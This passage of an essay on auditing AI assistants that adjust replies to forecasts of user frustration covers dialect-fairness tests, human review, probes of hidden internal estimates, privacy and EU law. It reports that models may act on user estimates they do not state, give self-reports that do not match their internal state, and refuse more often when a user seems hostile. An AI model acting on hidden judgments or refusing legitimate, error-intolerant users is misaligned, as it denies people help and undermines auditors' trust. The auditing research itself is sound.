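A system can be well calibrated overall and still treat some users unfairly, so the next step is to compare how often steering triggers on messages that differ only in dialect or bluntness. A difference between dialects is a fault, because the messages mean the same thing. Bluntness is harder to judge because it may predict hostility. The forecast can reasonably rise a little for a blunt message, but the user should still get equally good work.

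*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) offers a template for such tests. A language model rewrote 400 spoken requests to sound frustrated and impatient, keeping every number, option and constraint and adding no insults or threats. The researchers dropped 47 rewrites that had lost information, had people check the rest, and gave both versions to eight models that take speech directly. The models recognised the frustrated wording in 40% to 75% of recordings, but their accuracy on the requests changed by only −3.9 to +2.6 percentage points.

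That is encouraging, since it suggests models can register annoyance and still do the work. However, Luo and colleagues treated any change of up to 5 points as no change, and a developer might reasonably object to four extra wrong answers per hundred for annoyed users. Their tasks were also single requests, so an audit should include conversations with several failed fixes, where early steering would happen.

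Voice assistants need the same test with recordings. When the words were neutral and only the voice sounded frustrated, none of the eight models labelled more than 3.1% of the recordings as frustrated, although human listeners judged the voice correctly 65.3% of the time. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) describes a real clinical call in which a patient answered "No." twice, eighteen turns apart. Annotators heard frustration only in the second answer, but the two answers look the same in a transcript. An auditor who read only transcripts would miss part of what users were expressing.

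### Human review and appeals

People should also read a sample of conversations without knowing which ones the system steered. They can catch harms that the numbers don't reflect, such as a politely worded check-in that came across as a reprimand.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) provides a precedent for handling the logs. It masked identifying details before reviewers read production conversations, and drew a random sample of 2,000 from those a filter had marked as likely problems. Such a sample can help identify kinds of failure, but it can't show how common they are. An audit of steering also needs a random sample of all conversations, including those without a trigger.

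Users can correct some errors if they can see the triggers. According to earlier research summarised in *Through Their Eyes* (2025), people often have little idea what systems infer about them. When researchers showed people their own inferred data, people tended to reject the use of sensitive inferences by third parties. A developer could list past triggers on a settings page, with the change each one caused and a button to dispute it. Disputing a trigger should remove it from the user's record and affect later forecasts only by correcting them. Disputes wouldn't measure the error rate, though, because most people would never open the page.

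### Looking inside the model

A log records only the forecaster's triggers. The assistant is a language model that reads every message, and it may treat an annoyed user differently even when no forecast crosses a threshold. The holdout can't reveal this, because the assistant's own reactions are present in both groups, including the one with the forecaster switched off.

There is evidence that models can act on things they don't state. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to find out which side of a question the model itself favoured. On public policy, the model Ministral almost always followed the user's stated opinion, but a probe could still identify Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. The study looked at opinions, not moods, but a model's estimate of the user's mood could affect its reply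 in the same hidden way.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such estimates inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, including whether the user was hostile and whether they seemed frustrated or angry. They then compressed the model's internal activity into 128 numbers and trained this compression until a second copy of the model gave the same answers from those numbers, without seeing the conversation.

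Four of the estimates, those for hostility, scepticism of AI, intolerance of errors and bad faith, lay almost along one line inside the models. In one model, a user's position on this line predicted with 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse a request. Changing the estimate also changed how often the model refused the same request. This is worrying because the debugging user, who has good reason to be intolerant of errors, might be treated somewhat like someone with bad intentions. However, more than half of the training conversations were deliberately adversarial, which may have made the four traits look more alike than they would in ordinary use.

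A probe can also be less informative than it looks. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined earlier probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and social class with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. A simple classifier given only the user's words and letter patterns did about as well. The probes may therefore have been picking up the wording rather than a view the model had formed of the user. A probe for anger could similarly react to angry words in a story.

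Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same words spoken in two voices. In the two models they could look inside, a probe on the part that processes sound identified the frustrated voice about two-thirds of the time. At the point where the model answers, the probe's accuracy fell to 61% for one model and 54% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. So a model can contain information about a user's mood that has little influence on its answer.

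Probes also need realistic training data. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained them on conversations in which users introduced themselves with cues about who they were. Holmov and colleagues tested probes of this kind, which scored at least 0.98 on similar conversations but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural ones.

Asking the model what it assumes about a user takes less work. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, prompted models to describe what a user wanted. For people asking about personal conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. Probes based on these assumptions helped the researchers reduce flattery, so the answers had some connection to the models' behaviour. An assistant that assumed the debugging user was seeking validation would offer reassurance when the user wanted a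 fix.

But the answers may not describe what was going on before the question. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models' ratings of their own emotional states matched their internal activity after the question but not before it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), models almost never reported the emotional states that researchers had induced in them. Both studies asked models about themselves rather than about a user, but they give good reason not to base an audit on a model's account of why it changed a reply.

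Comparing matched messages is more dependable because it measures what the assistant does. If the assistant writes worse code for the blunt version of a request, it is steering, even if no one can find a trigger. Probes can then help explain the difference.

A developer can also make the forecast explicit from the start. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a system for counselling conversations that writes down how it expects a client's readiness to change to shift after a given reply. A similar record for hostility would be easy to audit. The system also mixes each prediction into its reading of the client's next message, which would be risky here. Suppose it predicted a 60% chance of hostility and the next message suggested only 10%. If the earlier prediction had a weight of 30%, the new estimate would be

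$$0.7 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 25\%$$

The user would still look fairly dangerous after a friendly message, only because of the old forecast. The log should therefore record the two numbers separately.

### Keeping records of people's moods

An audit needs records of people's moods, which are sensitive even when they are accurate, and often they won't be. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) found that language models tended to confuse the topic of a conversation with the speaker's mood. When someone used words like "scared" in a story about the past, the models tended to label the person's current state as negative, even if the person ended the conversation at ease.

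Restricting access to the records doesn't fully protect them. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) showed that an outsider can infer stored information about a user from how it affects an agent's choices, without seeing the records. Someone with access to a colleague's account might notice that the assistant was unusually guarded and guess why. The defences that reduced this leakage could also make the personalisation less useful.

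The simplest protection is to delete the mood estimate when the conversation ends. For the audit, a developer can keep the forecast, action, group and outcome for a limited time, and keep the text only for the sample that people review.

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban probably doesn't cover forecasts based on typed messages. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also limit the ban to biometric data, which includes typing patterns but not the content of written text. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could interpret the ban more broadly.

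The ban would therefore not cover an employer's coding assistant that read only what developers typed, but one that inferred frustration from their voices could break it. Customers have less protection than employees. The guidelines allow a call centre to use voice analysis to detect angry customers, though the Act treats permitted emotion recognition as high-risk and generally requires the business to tell people about it.

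The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to text. A forecast attached to someone's account is personal data, so the developer needs a legal basis for keeping it, and the user can ask for a copy and in many cases object to its use. The regulation protects health information more strictly, which could matter if a log described a user as unstable or depressed.
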